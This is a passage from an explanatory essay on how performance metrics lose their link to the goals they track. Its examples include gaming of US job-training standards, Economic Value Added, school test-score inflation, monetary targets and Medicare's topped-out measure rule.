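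Courty and Marschke approached the 16 centres from the experiment and, in early 1994, asked managers by telephone how they had responded. Three centres declined, and eleven of the others answered the relevant question. At nine of the eleven, staff had begun to monitor people between closure and the end of the follow-up period. One centre telephoned former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and offered counselling and help finding work to anyone without a job. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to keep someone on until the third month. The calls and the help stopped after week 13.

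Some of this may well have helped people, since a parent who gets childcare for the first three months of a job is more likely to keep the job. The answers also came from a handful of managers relying mostly on memory. But the sudden stop after week 13 suggests that centres were timing their help to the metric. When the department moved the date that counted by three months, centres shifted their attention to the new date.

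The department also dropped a metric in 1990, the cost per trainee placed in a job. Officials believed that it discouraged longer training, and firms that sold classroom courses had lobbied against it. Later research by Marschke, summarised by Heckman and colleagues, found that the two changes had opposite effects. The follow-up measures appeared to encourage intensive training of the kind that raises long-term earnings. Without the cost metric, however, centres offered more classroom vocational training, which was expensive and raised earnings less than the other main types did. The officials were right that the cost metric discouraged long courses, but those courses seem to have been the wrong ones for trainees, so evidence that a metric changes behaviour isn't enough to show that it does harm.

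From the start, centres could also improve their figures by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they began training, and many of them still had the same job when they finished. The department adjusted each centre's standard for local unemployment and some characteristics of its trainees, but not for others, such as employment history.

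The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which took effect in 2000, addressed some of these problems by extending the follow-up to six months, surveying trainees and their employers, and comparing people's earnings before and after the programme. That comparison is known to overstate the benefit of training, because people tend to enter just after their earnings have dipped, and on average those earnings would recover without any help. In 2002 the General Accounting Office still reported that the need to meet performance levels might be the main factor in deciding who received services.

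Courty and Marschke see this as trial and error, in which centres learn to game a metric, the department finds out and changes it, and the centres learn to game the new one. They allow that politics or lobbying might explain some of the changes, but they found no evidence of this for the ones they studied, apart from the possible influence of the classroom vendors.

The metric may have been a poor proxy from the start, though. Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith concluded from the available research that the standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings, but did lead to attempts to game them. The same doubt applies to Job Corps, another federal training programme. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, found that its centres' performance measures were not correlated with their estimated effects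 on trainees, even after adjustment for differences between the centres. If a metric was never correlated with the goal, gaming can't have weakened the correlation, and it would be misleading to say that the metric had decayed.

### A test for distortion

To tell whether a metric was always poor or became poor once it was rewarded, someone has to compare it with the goal before and after the reward begins. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed measuring the correlation between metric and goal at both points. If the correlation falls, people are probably raising the metric in ways that don't serve the goal. The test is useful because it doesn't require catching staff gaming the metric, which is usually difficult since they have good reason to hide it.

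Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, applied a version of the test to the job-training programme, using the introduction of the follow-up measures. They found evidence consistent with distortion, but other economists have since described the support as "weak". This may be partly because the correlation was already low. The test also cannot detect gaming that every centre does to the same extent. It requires data on the goal itself from before and after a measure is introduced, which most organisations lack.

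A company listed on a stock exchange has something close to a measure of its goal, because the return to its shareholders is public. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, therefore ran the test on Economic Value Added, the metric that spread so quickly among American firms in the mid-1990s. They calculated a simple version of it from company accounts:

value added = operating profit after tax − cost of capital × capital employed

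If capital costs 10%, a firm that earns $15 million after tax on $100 million of capital has added $5 million of value. A manager is meant to raise that figure by earning more from the same capital, but can also raise this year's figure by turning down an investment that would pay off in five years.

Sloof and van Praag identified 67 firms on the New York Stock Exchange that had tied board members' pay to yearly changes in Economic Value Added, starting in 1995 on average. Most of these firms used no other metric in their short-term bonus plans. Sloof and van Praag treated shareholder returns relative to other companies as the goal, and looked at periods of eight and ten years on either side of adoption. They matched each adopter with a firm of similar size in the same industry that did not use the metric for pay. After they dropped firms with too few years of data, 34 pairs remained.

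Over the eight-year periods, the average correlation among adopters fell from 0.295 to 0.070, while among the comparison firms it rose slightly. But the adopters' correlation was already far higher than the comparison firms' 0.012 before they changed anyone's pay, so the fall may not show that the reward spoiled the metric.

### When the metric was lucky to begin with

A board is more likely to choose a metric that has recently tracked what shareholders want. Part of such a record is usually luck, and with only eight annual figures that part can be large. Over eight years, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Boards will therefore tend to pick lucky metrics, and in the following years the correlation will drop towards its usual level even if nobody games anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

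The same thing can happen in any company that tests a dozen metrics and keeps the one that has best predicted contract renewals. A year later, that metric will probably predict renewals less well, and someone will attribute the decline to Goodhart's law.

To deal with this, Sloof and van Praag formed a second set of 31 pairs for each period, in which the comparison firm had almost the same correlation as the adopter before the change. Luck should then have faded to a similar extent in both groups. These are the average correlations between the metric and relative shareholder returns:

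| Comparison firms matched on | Years on each side | Adopters, before and after | Comparison firms, before and after | Extra fall among adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 | 0.295, 0.070 | 0.012, 0.104 | 0.317 |
| Industry and size | 10 | 0.272, 0.080 | 0.057, 0.106 | 0.241 |
| Earlier correlation | 8 | 0.232, 0.006 | 0.236, 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Earlier correlation | 10 | 0.260, 0.049 | 0.263, 0.144 | 0.093 |

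With the better match, the extra fall is much smaller. It is statistically significant at the 5% level over eight years (p = 0.029) but not over ten (p = 0.135). These are one-sided tests, which count only a larger fall among adopters as evidence. A two-sided test would put the eight-year result at about 0.058, just above the 5% level. The comparison firms' correlation also fell, by about a quarter as much as the adopters' over eight years and by more than half as much over ten. On those figures, a manager who looked only at the adopters would have blamed the reward for a good deal of decline that it didn't cause.

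Sloof and van Praag conclude that the metric is distorted and that gaming is part of the reason. Their evidence for gaming is the covariance between the metric and shareholder returns, which should fall if executives raise the metric in ways that harm the firm. The difference between adopters and comparison firms was significant in every version of the test, but most of it came from a rise among the comparison firms. The fall among adopters was not significant at the 5% level in any version, so the conclusion about gaming depends on assuming that their covariance would otherwise have risen as it did among the comparison firms.

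Based on the study, paying executives on Economic Value Added probably weakened its link with shareholder returns, though the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Boards weren't necessarily wrong to use it. Sloof and van Praag point out that every realistic measure of an executive's contribution is somewhat distorted, and Economic Value Added may be less so than most.

### Scores that rise until the test changes

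Schools show more clearly how people learn to move a metric, because researchers can give pupils a second test in the same subject. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Daniel Koretz and colleagues, 1991) examined a large American school district where schools were under pressure to raise their results. When the district replaced its old test with a new one, the average mathematics score of third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) dropped by about half a school year. By the fourth year of the new test, scores had climbed back to roughly their level on the old one.

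The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes. The pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had in the last year of its official use. Someone who looked only at the new test would have concluded that mathematics had improved by half a year. Pupils' general knowledge of mathematics had probably changed rather little, and teachers had moved from preparing them for one set of questions to another. Score inflation is researchers' term for the part of a rise in scores that doesn't carry over to other tests of the same subject.

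Some of the drop in scores on a new test may come from pupils' unfamiliarity with its layout. That would be a reason not to panic in the first year, but the old scores would still have been too high. If knowing the old test's layout improved pupils' results by half a year, those results overstated their mathematics by about that much.

Test scores can become inflated within two years. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that after Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and penalties for schools, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in the first two years. That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to above 77% of it. Over the same period, Kentucky's fourth-graders made no progress in reading on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no consequences for their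 schools. The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so some difference was expected, but a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in content.

Chicago began to hold schools and pupils accountable for test results in 1996–97, and scores in mathematics and reading rose sharply. According to Brian Jacob's study of the policy, as described by Heckman and colleagues, teachers also placed more children in special education, pre-emptively held some back a year and spent less time on science and social studies. In Joiner's terms, they were distorting the system, although extra lessons in reading and mathematics may also have improved pupils' learning in those subjects.

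Other teachers distorted the data by cheating. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt developed a way to detect this by looking for classes in which scores fluctuated unexpectedly and pupils gave suspiciously similar patterns of answers. A good teacher may produce a sudden jump in scores, and pupils who had the same lessons may make the same mistakes, but the two signs should not keep appearing together unless some teachers are cheating.

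## When circumstances or successful control break the link to the goal

A metric can lose its connection with the goal even when nobody games it. In 1999, Wiebrens and Essers published a study of the share of crimes that the Dutch police solved. The share was falling, which suggested that the police were getting worse. But over the same period, the Dutch authorities had arrested, prosecuted and punished more offenders than before. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, the study attributed this contradiction to changes in the crimes.

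The police were catching more people who had committed a crime together, such as vandalism, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average. Suppose they record 1,000 crimes a year and arrest 100 offenders who have committed three crimes each, which solves 300 crimes, or 30%. If they later arrest 150 offenders but solve only 1.6 crimes per arrest, they solve 240 crimes, or 24%, despite making 50% more arrests.

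Crime had also become more violent, and the metric gave a felony no more weight than a misdemeanour. If an assault takes a detective 40 hours to solve and a case of vandalism takes five, 400 hours will solve either 80 cases of vandalism, or 40 of them and five assaults. The second option is probably the better use of the time, but it nearly halves the number of crimes solved.

Gaming is an unlikely explanation, since it would have pushed the figure up. The police also had less reason to game it then, because performance targets came to the Dutch force only after 2002, according to *Coping with targets* (2005). This looks like drift, which also occurs in medicine when new evidence changes what counts as good care.

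Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator, not the police, was at fault and should be dropped. They were probably right about the indicator, but the evidence that the police had improved is weaker. Five vandals caught together add five arrests but only one solved crime, so the same change that lowered the share of crimes solved also inflated the number of arrests. Replacing the first measure with the second would have overstated police performance instead of understating it. Weighting crimes by seriousness might have partly corrected the original indicator.

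### When the bottleneck moves

Sometimes a metric stops being useful because people acted on it and succeeded. Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who became a management writer, built the theory of constraints around this problem and popularised it in the novel *The Goal* (1984). The theory starts from the observation that a chain of steps can go no faster than its slowest step, the constraint or bottleneck. Goldratt advises managers to find the bottleneck, get as much as they can from its existing capacity, run the other steps at the pace it needs, and then, if necessary, add capacity to it. Once the bottleneck has gone, they should start again and not let habit become the next bottleneck.

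Suppose every unit in a plant passes through step A and then step B. A can handle 40 units an hour and B can handle 60, so the plant produces 40. Any change in A's output changes the plant's output by the same amount, so a manager can track the plant's output by watching A.

The company then buys a faster machine and raises A to 70 units an hour. The plant's output rises only to 60, because B is now the bottleneck. Whether A runs at 65, 70 or 75, the plant still produces 60. A manager who keeps pushing for more output from A will only get more unfinished goods. At 70 units an hour, A makes ten more than B can take, or 400 in a forty-hour week.

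Suppose the speed of each step varies independently by up to five units an hour in either direction. Before the purchase, the correlation between A's speed and the plant's output is 1. Afterwards, A's correlation is 0 and B's is 1. If the company had raised A only to 60, either step might be the slower one in a given hour. With no buffer stock between them, each step's speed would have a correlation of about 0.61 with the plant's output.

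A's figures are as accurate as ever, and they vary as much as they did before, so a check for saturation would find nothing wrong. The decay also has little to do with age. It happens on the day the new machine starts work, whether the company has been tracking A for ten weeks or ten years. (A's output is still worth an alarm, because the plant will suffer if it ever falls below 60.)

The helpdesk may have the same problem. While callers are waiting, answering speed limits how many problems the company can solve in a day. Once staff answer nearly every call promptly, the limit may be the number of technicians who can handle the harder cases. Answering faster then only moves the queue from the telephone to the technicians' inbox, so the manager should track how long cases wait there.

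### Britain's experience with money

Goodhart's own example combines changed circumstances with attempts at control. The goal was low inflation, and the metric was the stock of money. Velocity connects the two:

velocity = national income in a year / stock of money

If velocity stays at 3, £100 billion of money corresponds to a national income of £300 billion, and when money grows by 10%, income should also grow by about 10%. An economy can seldom produce 10% more in a year, so most of the increase will come from higher prices.

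In *The importance of money*, a Bank of England paper of June 1970, Goodhart and Crockett reported that money and incomes had grown at about the same rate over the previous fifty or so years. The relationship was loose over one or two quarters but much closer over two years or more.

Goodhart and Crockett also gave a reason why the stable relationship between money and incomes might not last. The Bank liked to prevent large swings in interest rates. When incomes rose, people needed more money and sold financial assets to get it. The Bank bought some of those assets to hold interest rates down, which increased the stock of money. Money and incomes therefore rose together partly because of how the Bank operated. Goodhart and Crockett warned that past stability was no guarantee if the authorities changed "the rules of the game".

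In September 1971 the authorities introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which abolished the ceilings on bank lending and ended the large banks' agreement on interest rates. Banks began to bid against each other for big deposits, which gave companies a new reason to hold money they had no plans to spend.

Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* tests how well equations that fitted data from 1963 to 1971 predicted the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation underpredicted growth in nine quarters, eight of them by more than twice its standard error. For M1, a narrow measure made up mostly of cash and current accounts, only two errors were that large. The relationship had broken down mainly for the kinds of deposit that the reform had made more attractive.

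More data from the 1960s would hardly have helped. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the banks' cartel had fixed the gaps between interest rates for decades, so nobody knew how people would react when those gaps changed. In the autumn of 1969, Goodhart and two colleagues at the Bank had each written an internal paper on the options, and all three warned that if the ceilings and the cartel both went, the Bank would still need some way to restrain banks from bidding for deposits.

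The velocity of M3 stayed between 2.94 and 3.23 from 1963 to 1971, according to figures in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. It had fallen to 2.56 by 1974 but was back at 3.26 in 1976, which means that incomes had caught up with the extra money. Much of the rise in incomes came from higher prices, with inflation above 20% in 1975. The oil shock contributed to that inflation, so money growth doesn't explain all of it, but anyone who discarded the money figures in 1974 because the equation had failed may have lost a good warning of inflation.

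This first break came before the British government adopted its first money target in 1976. For most of the next decade, the target applied to £M3, the sterling part of M3. The second break lasted longer. Velocity, which is national income divided by the stock of money, rose to 3.67 in 1980 and then fell every year, to 2.64 in 1986. £M3 rose by 123% between May 1979 and March 1986, according to Hansard (1986), yet inflation fell from a peak of over 20% to about 3%.

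The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, a lecture the Governor gave in October 1986, reviewed the record on £M3 targets. The authorities had met only two of the last six annual targets, one of them after the government had raised the target range. The lecture attributed much of £M3's fast growth to financial change. Britain had abolished exchange controls in 1979 and the remaining direct controls on banks in 1980, and banks and building societies were now competing hard for both borrowers and savers. The share of the big London banks' deposits held in accounts that paid no interest or in traditional seven-day accounts fell from 71% in 1980 to 41% in 1985. People and firms were using bank deposits more as savings, and money held as savings doesn't push up prices in the way that money about to be spent does.

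In the March 1987 Budget speech (Hansard, 1987), the Chancellor dropped the explicit target for broad money but said that the government would continue to take the measure into account.

It is debatable whether the relationship had broken. Taylor's *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* includes the interest rate on the new high-interest chequing accounts and finds a stable demand for £M3 from 1964 to 1985, with no sign of a break in 1971. Its equation also forecast well for the twenty quarters from 1981. The link to incomes may therefore have been repairable, but repairing it in 1980 would have been hard because forecasters could not have known what interest those accounts would pay or how many people would want them.

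It is also unclear how much of the damage the targets caused. *Goodhart's law* argues that they caused some, because in most countries the relationship that had failed worst by 1975 was the one for the central bank's chosen target. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, supposedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." But the chosen measures' good record was presumably partly luck, as with Economic Value Added, and that alone could make them deteriorate most. Luck can't explain why they would end up less reliable than the measures nobody had chosen, if that is what happened. In Britain, deregulation explains much of the damage, which leaves less for the targets to explain.

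### Friedman's thermostat

A heating system with a good thermostat burns a lot of fuel on cold days and little on warm ones, while the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who recorded only fuel use and room temperature would find no correlation between them and might conclude that the boiler doesn't heat the room. The outdoor temperature wouldn't correlate with the room temperature either.

The economics blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative, quoted in Washington Monthly, uses driving to explain the same problem. A skilled driver presses the accelerator on the way up a hill and eases off on the way down, so the speed hardly changes. A passenger who knew nothing about cars could conclude that neither hills nor accelerators affect speed. If the driver presses a little too gently on the way up, the passenger will even see the car slow whenever the driver presses the pedal.

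Milton Friedman is the economist best known for arguing that the quantity of money determines inflation. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), he compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. Velocity rose sharply in the 1990s, to nearly 20% above its trend in 1997, and then fell back. By Friedman's account, the Federal Reserve offset both movements, holding money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity was rising and letting it reach 7.5% a year while velocity was falling. Inflation stayed low even though money growth more than doubled.

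Friedman had once wanted central banks to increase the money supply at a constant rate, which would have let those swings in velocity affect spending and prices. In June 2003, two months before the article, the Hayek Center (2003) quoted him as conceding that using the quantity of money as a target "has not been a success".

A small model shows how quickly good control can remove a correlation. Suppose a helpdesk forecasts the number of calls for each day and schedules extra staff when the forecast is high. Let X be the forecast, measured from its average, and Y the time callers wait, also measured from its average. If the manager did nothing, Y would equal X plus noise, ε. Extra staff remove a share k of the effect, so

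Y = (1 − k)X + ε

If X has a variance of 1 and the noise is independent of X with a variance of 0.25, the correlation between forecast and waiting time is

correlation = (1 − k) / √((1 − k)² + 0.25)

| Share of the effect that staffing offsets, k | Correlation of forecast and waiting time | Standard deviation of waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
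| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | −0.37 | 0.54 |

The forecast is equally accurate in every row. When nobody uses it, its correlation with waiting time is 0.89, but it doesn't help callers. When the manager uses it perfectly, the correlation is zero and waiting times are as steady as they can be. In the last row, the manager overreacts, and callers wait longest on the days forecast to be quiet.

Suppose head office now reviews its metrics, sees a correlation of zero and scraps the forecast just when it is most useful. The manager then has nothing to plan by, so k goes back to 0 and the standard deviation of waiting times more than doubles, from 0.50 to 1.12.

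The argument can be abused, because the owner of any useless metric can claim that it doesn't correlate with the goal only because it is managed so well. Perfect control would produce zero correlation, but so would an irrelevant metric that nobody acted on. The claim is credible only if people change what they do when the metric moves.

If they do, the model is some help. Suppose the forecast has become worthless, but the manager still schedules staff by it as closely as before (k = 1). Waiting time is now −X + ε, and its correlation with the forecast is −0.89. Callers get through fastest on the days forecast to be busy, because there are extra staff but no extra calls. A correlation near zero, together with real changes in staffing, is therefore a fairly good sign that the forecast still works. This assumes that extra staff shorten the wait. If they make no difference, a worthless forecast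 will also have a correlation of zero.

The Bank of England's *No money, no inflation* applies similar reasoning to money. Stable underlying relationships can produce unstable short-run correlations, so an unstable correlation is weak evidence that money no longer matters for inflation. This is a fair defence of watching money, but the thermostat analogy fits Friedman's account of the United States better than it fits Britain in the 1980s. The British authorities missed most of their £M3 targets, and the Governor attributed this to changes in banks and their customers.

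The blog suggests looking at the steepest hills, where the car slows down even though the driver has the pedal on the floor. The helpdesk equivalent is a day when the forecast is high and the manager has nobody left to call in. If callers wait much longer than usual on such days, the forecast still predicts how busy the helpdesk will be.

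## Tests for whether a metric is still useful

A correlation near zero can come from a worthless forecast or from a good one that managers act on, so one statistic is seldom enough to judge a metric. Health services have had to judge many metrics because they pay thousands of doctors and hospitals according to long lists of them.

### Paying family doctors by indicator

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays family doctors' practices for points they earn on a list of indicators. A typical clinical indicator is the share of a practice's diabetic patients whose blood pressure it has measured in the past 15 months. By 2010 the list had 134 indicators, worth up to 1,000 points. In 2008 the Department of Health decided to replace indicators regularly, and in autumn 2009 it agreed with the doctors' negotiators to remove eight, worth 28 points, in April 2011.

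Reeves, Doran, Valderas and colleagues (2010) explained the choice in *How to identify when a performance indicator has run its course* and proposed a method for later ones. They were advising NICE, the body that helps to develop the framework, on removing indicators. An indicator is a candidate for removal if it passes five statistical checks:

- The average achievement rate, which is the percentage of eligible patients for whom practices met the indicator, is high.
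- The rate has stayed high, or has risen and then levelled off.
- Achievement varies little between practices, after allowing for factors outside their control.
- Practices exclude few patients from the calculation, and the trend gives no cause for concern.
- The rate of exclusions also varies little between practices.

The last two checks are needed because a practice may "except" a patient, or leave them out of the calculation, if they are extremely frail or unable to take a certain drug, for example. Suppose a practice has 100 diabetic patients and controls blood pressure in 76 of them. If it excepts ten of the others, its rate rises from 76% to 84% (76 out of 90) with no change in anyone's health. The exceptions may be proper, but a high exception rate can also mean that doctors don't find the indicator useful. Reeves and colleagues would therefore want to know the reason before anyone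 removed the indicator.

They set no single threshold for "high", because some indicators can never get as close to 100% as others. One solution they suggest is to use the rates that the top 10% of practices achieved in an indicator's first year as the standard for all practices in later years.

Two indicators for diabetes show how the checks work. One paid practices for measuring patients' blood pressure. The median practice measured it in 98.8% of patients in 2005–6 and 98.9% two years later. The middle half of practices lay between 97.9% and 99.6%, and the median exception rate was 1%. More than 99% of practices earned the maximum points, at a cost of £3.1 million a year. Practices had almost no room left to improve, and the negotiators agreed to remove this indicator and seven others.

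The other indicator, which was kept, paid practices for keeping diabetic patients' blood pressure at or below 145/85. Median achievement had risen moderately to about 80%, and the exception rate was 5.7%. About a tenth of practices achieved at least 90% while excepting fewer than 2% of patients, which Reeves and colleagues took as evidence that others could do better. Luck is unlikely to explain many of those results, because in a practice with 200 diabetic patients and a true rate of 80%, the standard deviation from chance is only about 2.8 points. But some of those practices may have had healthier patients, so the best rate isn't necessarily achievable everywhere.

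The pair also shows why a saturated metric may provide little information about the goal. Nearly every practice measured blood pressure, but a fifth of patients at the median practice still had readings that were too high or had no recent reading. Five of the eight indicators due for removal paid practices only for measuring something, and each had a partner that paid them for controlling it.

### When the statistics are not enough

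An indicator can pass all five checks and still be worth keeping. Reeves and colleagues list several reasons, such as keeping a balance between diseases and listening to health professionals' concerns about workload. Patients may also fear that their illness will lose priority. When the Department of Health asked for ideas for new indicators in 2007, it received 153 in five weeks, 52% of them from national disease societies or local patient groups.

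Medical evidence can also change. One indicator in the framework counted patients on lithium whose blood level of the drug had been in the safe and effective range at some point in the past six months. Lithium treats bipolar disorder and is dangerous at too high a dose. NICE guidance from 2006 called for a test every three months normally, and a later safety alert reported 567 errors in lithium dosage, five of them in primary care. A practice that tested everyone twice a year could score well while falling short of the guidance. Data on achievement or exceptions would not reveal this drift, so somebody has to read the new guidance and compare it with the indicator.

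Reeves and colleagues also considered an economic test, in which an indicator stays if its health benefits are worth more than its costs. They recommend it mainly for indicators tied directly to treatment. The health benefit of a blood pressure reading is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the doctor does next.

Their five checks describe the recent past and, as they acknowledge, do not predict how doctors will behave once the payment stops. An indicator's achievement rate might be 99% either because measuring blood pressure has become routine or because practices are paid to measure it.

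### Medicare's rule for "topped out" measures

The United States has turned a similar judgement into a formula. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, cuts hospitals' base payments by 2% and shares the money out again according to their scores on a set of measures. The eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, gives eight grounds on which the agency in charge may remove a measure. The first is that a measure is "topped out", with performance uniformly high. This requires two conditions:

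1. Performance at the 75th and 90th percentiles is statistically indistinguishable.
2. The truncated coefficient of variation is at most 0.10.

The 75th percentile is the score that three-quarters of hospitals do not exceed, and the 90th is the score that nine-tenths do not exceed. To calculate the truncated coefficient of variation, an analyst discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of scores, then divides the standard deviation of the rest by their mean. The regulation does not define "indistinguishable", but the agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), defines it for dialysis centres, where it applies the same two conditions. CMS's *Analysis of Topped-Out Measures Finalized for the PY 2016 ESRD QIP* (2014) requires the two percentiles to be within two standard errors of each other. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate such as an average.

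The rule is still in force. Its section was last amended in August 2023. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the annual rule issued on 31 July 2026, lists changes to five mortality measures in the programme but none to the test.

The second condition is easy to meet. Suppose that, after trimming, hospitals average 97 on one measure with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 60 on another with a standard deviation of 5. The coefficients are

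1.5 / 97 = 0.015 and 5 / 60 = 0.083

Both are below 0.10, although hospitals have 40 points left to gain on the second measure. The first condition therefore has to prevent useful measures from being removed. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve, the two percentiles are about 1.2 points apart on the first measure and 3.8 points apart on the second. With 3,000 hospitals, two standard errors are less than 0.1 points on the first measure and about 0.2 points on the second, so neither measure is topped out.

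An average of 97 with so little variation doesn't count because the gap between the percentiles and the standard error shrink together. The standard errors in CMS's dialysis figures match the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of centres. On a bell curve, the gap is always 0.61 standard deviations, while two standard errors are 2/√N standard deviations for N centres, so the gap is within two standard errors only if N is ten or fewer. With more centres, a measure can meet the first condition only if scores depart from a bell curve, usually by piling up at a ceiling.

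CMS's dialysis results for 2013 include examples of each situation. For the haemoglobin measure, where a lower score is better, the table gives the 25th and 10th percentiles instead.

| Measure | Centres | The two percentiles | Two standard errors | Truncated coefficient | Both conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who received enough haemodialysis | 5,666 | 96.1, 97.5 | 0.26 | 0.04 | No |
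| Patients treated through a fistula | 5,561 | 72.3, 78.6 | 0.32 | 0.14 | No |
| Patients with haemoglobin above 12 g/dL | 5,521 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.04 | below 0.01 | Yes |
| Children who received enough haemodialysis | 10 | 94.5, 98.0 | 5.42 | 0.08 | Yes |

The haemoglobin measure is clearly saturated, since at least three-quarters of centres had no patients above the limit. The children's measure met both conditions only because so few centres treated enough children to be included. CMS pointed out the large standard error, and when it lowered the minimum number of patients and included 169 centres, the coefficient rose to 0.22 and the measure no longer met both conditions.

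The adult measure is harder to judge. Its top percentiles are 1.4 points apart, far more than two standard errors, so under this rule it stays in use. But that standard error is for the average across all centres, not for a single centre's score. At a centre with 100 patients and a true rate of 97%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Much of the difference between a good centre and a very good one may therefore be luck, which this rule doesn't measure, though the variance formula does.

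The coefficient also depends on whether the analyst counts patients with a catheter or patients without one. In the trimmed data, an average of 10.8% of dialysis patients used a catheter, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Dividing 5.6 by 10.8 gives 0.52, which fails the second condition. Counting patients without a catheter, as CMS does, raises the mean to 89.2% and lowers the coefficient to 0.06, which passes. In a later round, CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) found that none of fourteen measures met both conditions, although it marked eight as meeting the second. One of those eight, an infection ratio with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.57, should have failed the second condition, because the stated formula gives 0.59. The mistake didn't change the result, because the measure failed the first condition anyway.

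Medicare's other grounds for removal cover some of what the formula misses. For example, CMS may remove a measure that no longer matches clinical guidelines, that costs more than it is worth, or on which better scores don't lead to better patient outcomes. These other grounds all call for judgement. CMS doesn't have to remove a measure that meets any of the eight grounds, so the measure stays unless CMS acts.

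### How gaming can pass for success

Neither the British checks nor the American formula can show that the scores are honest. Suppose each of twenty helpdesks properly answers 75% of its calls within thirty seconds. Ten of them then start picking up most of their remaining calls in time and putting those callers on hold, which raises their reported share to 98%. The average is now 86.5%, the standard deviation is 11.5 points and the coefficient of variation is 0.13. The metric is not topped out under Medicare's rule. It seems to distinguish ten excellent sites from ten mediocre ones, so head office may tell the honest sites to copy the ones that are inflating their scores.

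A year later all twenty have learned the trick and report 98%. The two percentiles are equal and the coefficient is zero, so the metric counts as topped out. Head office might retire it and congratulate everyone, even though a quarter of callers are still waiting on hold. The metric would also look topped out on the British checks, because the average would be high, the trend flat and the variation low.

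The American formula also doesn't test whether performance is high, although the regulation's wording requires it to be. If nobody had gamed the metric, all twenty sites would have reported 75%, and both numerical conditions would still have been met. The British checks would catch this because they start with the average.

To detect whether sites are gaming the metric, head office needs evidence that doesn't come from the sites, such as a sample of recorded calls. Courty and Marschke's comparison of the metric with the goal before and after a reward begins could also help, but not if every site games the metric to the same extent.

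### Separating a signal from routine variation

Most companies have one number that goes up and down each week, not thousands of hospitals to compare. A control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, helps them decide which of those movements deserve an explanation. Donald Wheeler's *Understanding Variation* popularised a simple version for managers.

Suppose a helpdesk's technicians close 53, 50, 46, 50 and 51 difficult cases in five successive weeks. The mean is 50. The moving range is the difference between one week and the next, ignoring whether it is a rise or a fall, so the ranges are 3, 4, 4 and 1, and their average is 3. The limits of the chart are

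mean ± 2.66 × average moving range = 50 ± 2.66 × 3

or about 42 and 58. A real chart needs more than five weeks of data, but the arithmetic is the same. If the technicians close 45 cases next week, the manager has no reason to call a meeting. If they close 39, something has probably happened.

The 2.66 is three standard deviations expressed in average moving ranges. When weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve, the average moving range is 1.128 standard deviations, and 3/1.128 is 2.66. An unchanged process will then produce a figure outside the limits about once in 370 weeks.

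Many users add a second rule to catch smaller changes that last, which treats eight figures in a row on the same side of the mean as a signal. If the true average rises from 50 to 53, a weekly figure will seldom exceed 58, but eight in a row above 50 will usually appear within a few months.

This partly answers Cedric Chin's objection about noisy metrics. A manager can calculate the limits from the weeks before a change and see whether later figures fall outside them. But the chart doesn't identify the cause. If the figure jumps in the week the company installs new software and hires two technicians, either change could be responsible.

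Control charts can also mislead. Figures that drift slowly have small moving ranges, which makes the limits too narrow and produces false signals. A rise in calls every January will look like an unusual event unless someone allows for it. Above all, a chart of one metric contains no information about the goal. If staff learn to inflate the number, it rises, crosses the upper limit and settles at a higher level, as it would if the service had improved.

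### When an input stops driving the output

Charting an input metric alongside an output metric can reveal more than charting either alone. An input metric is a number that a team can change directly, and an output metric is the business result it is meant to drive. For example, the helpdesk's input could be the number of follow-up calls it makes to customers each week, and its output could be the number of contracts customers renew.

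At first the staff make about 50 follow-up calls a week, with limits of 42 and 58. Customers renew about 30 contracts, with an average moving range of 2, so the limits for renewals are about 25 and 35. The company then asks for more calls, and they rise to 70. Two months later renewals settle at around 38, above their old upper limit. Both charts show a signal, and the output's comes after the input's, so the manager has fair evidence that the calls help.

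The following year the input rises again, from 70 to 90 calls, but renewals stay near 38, and no week falls outside the new limits of about 33 and 43. Perhaps the staff have already called every customer who was in doubt, or the customers who still leave do so because of the price. Either way, pushing for 110 calls is unlikely to raise renewals, and the company should look for another input. The call count may still seem like a good metric, since it is accurate, far from any ceiling and responsive to effort.

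The manager has to allow enough time before drawing that conclusion. If the extra calls did add two renewals a week, it would take about 33 weeks on average for one week to land above the upper limit, and about 16 for the rule of eight in a row to detect the change. Someone who checked after a month would probably see neither signal and drop an input that was working.

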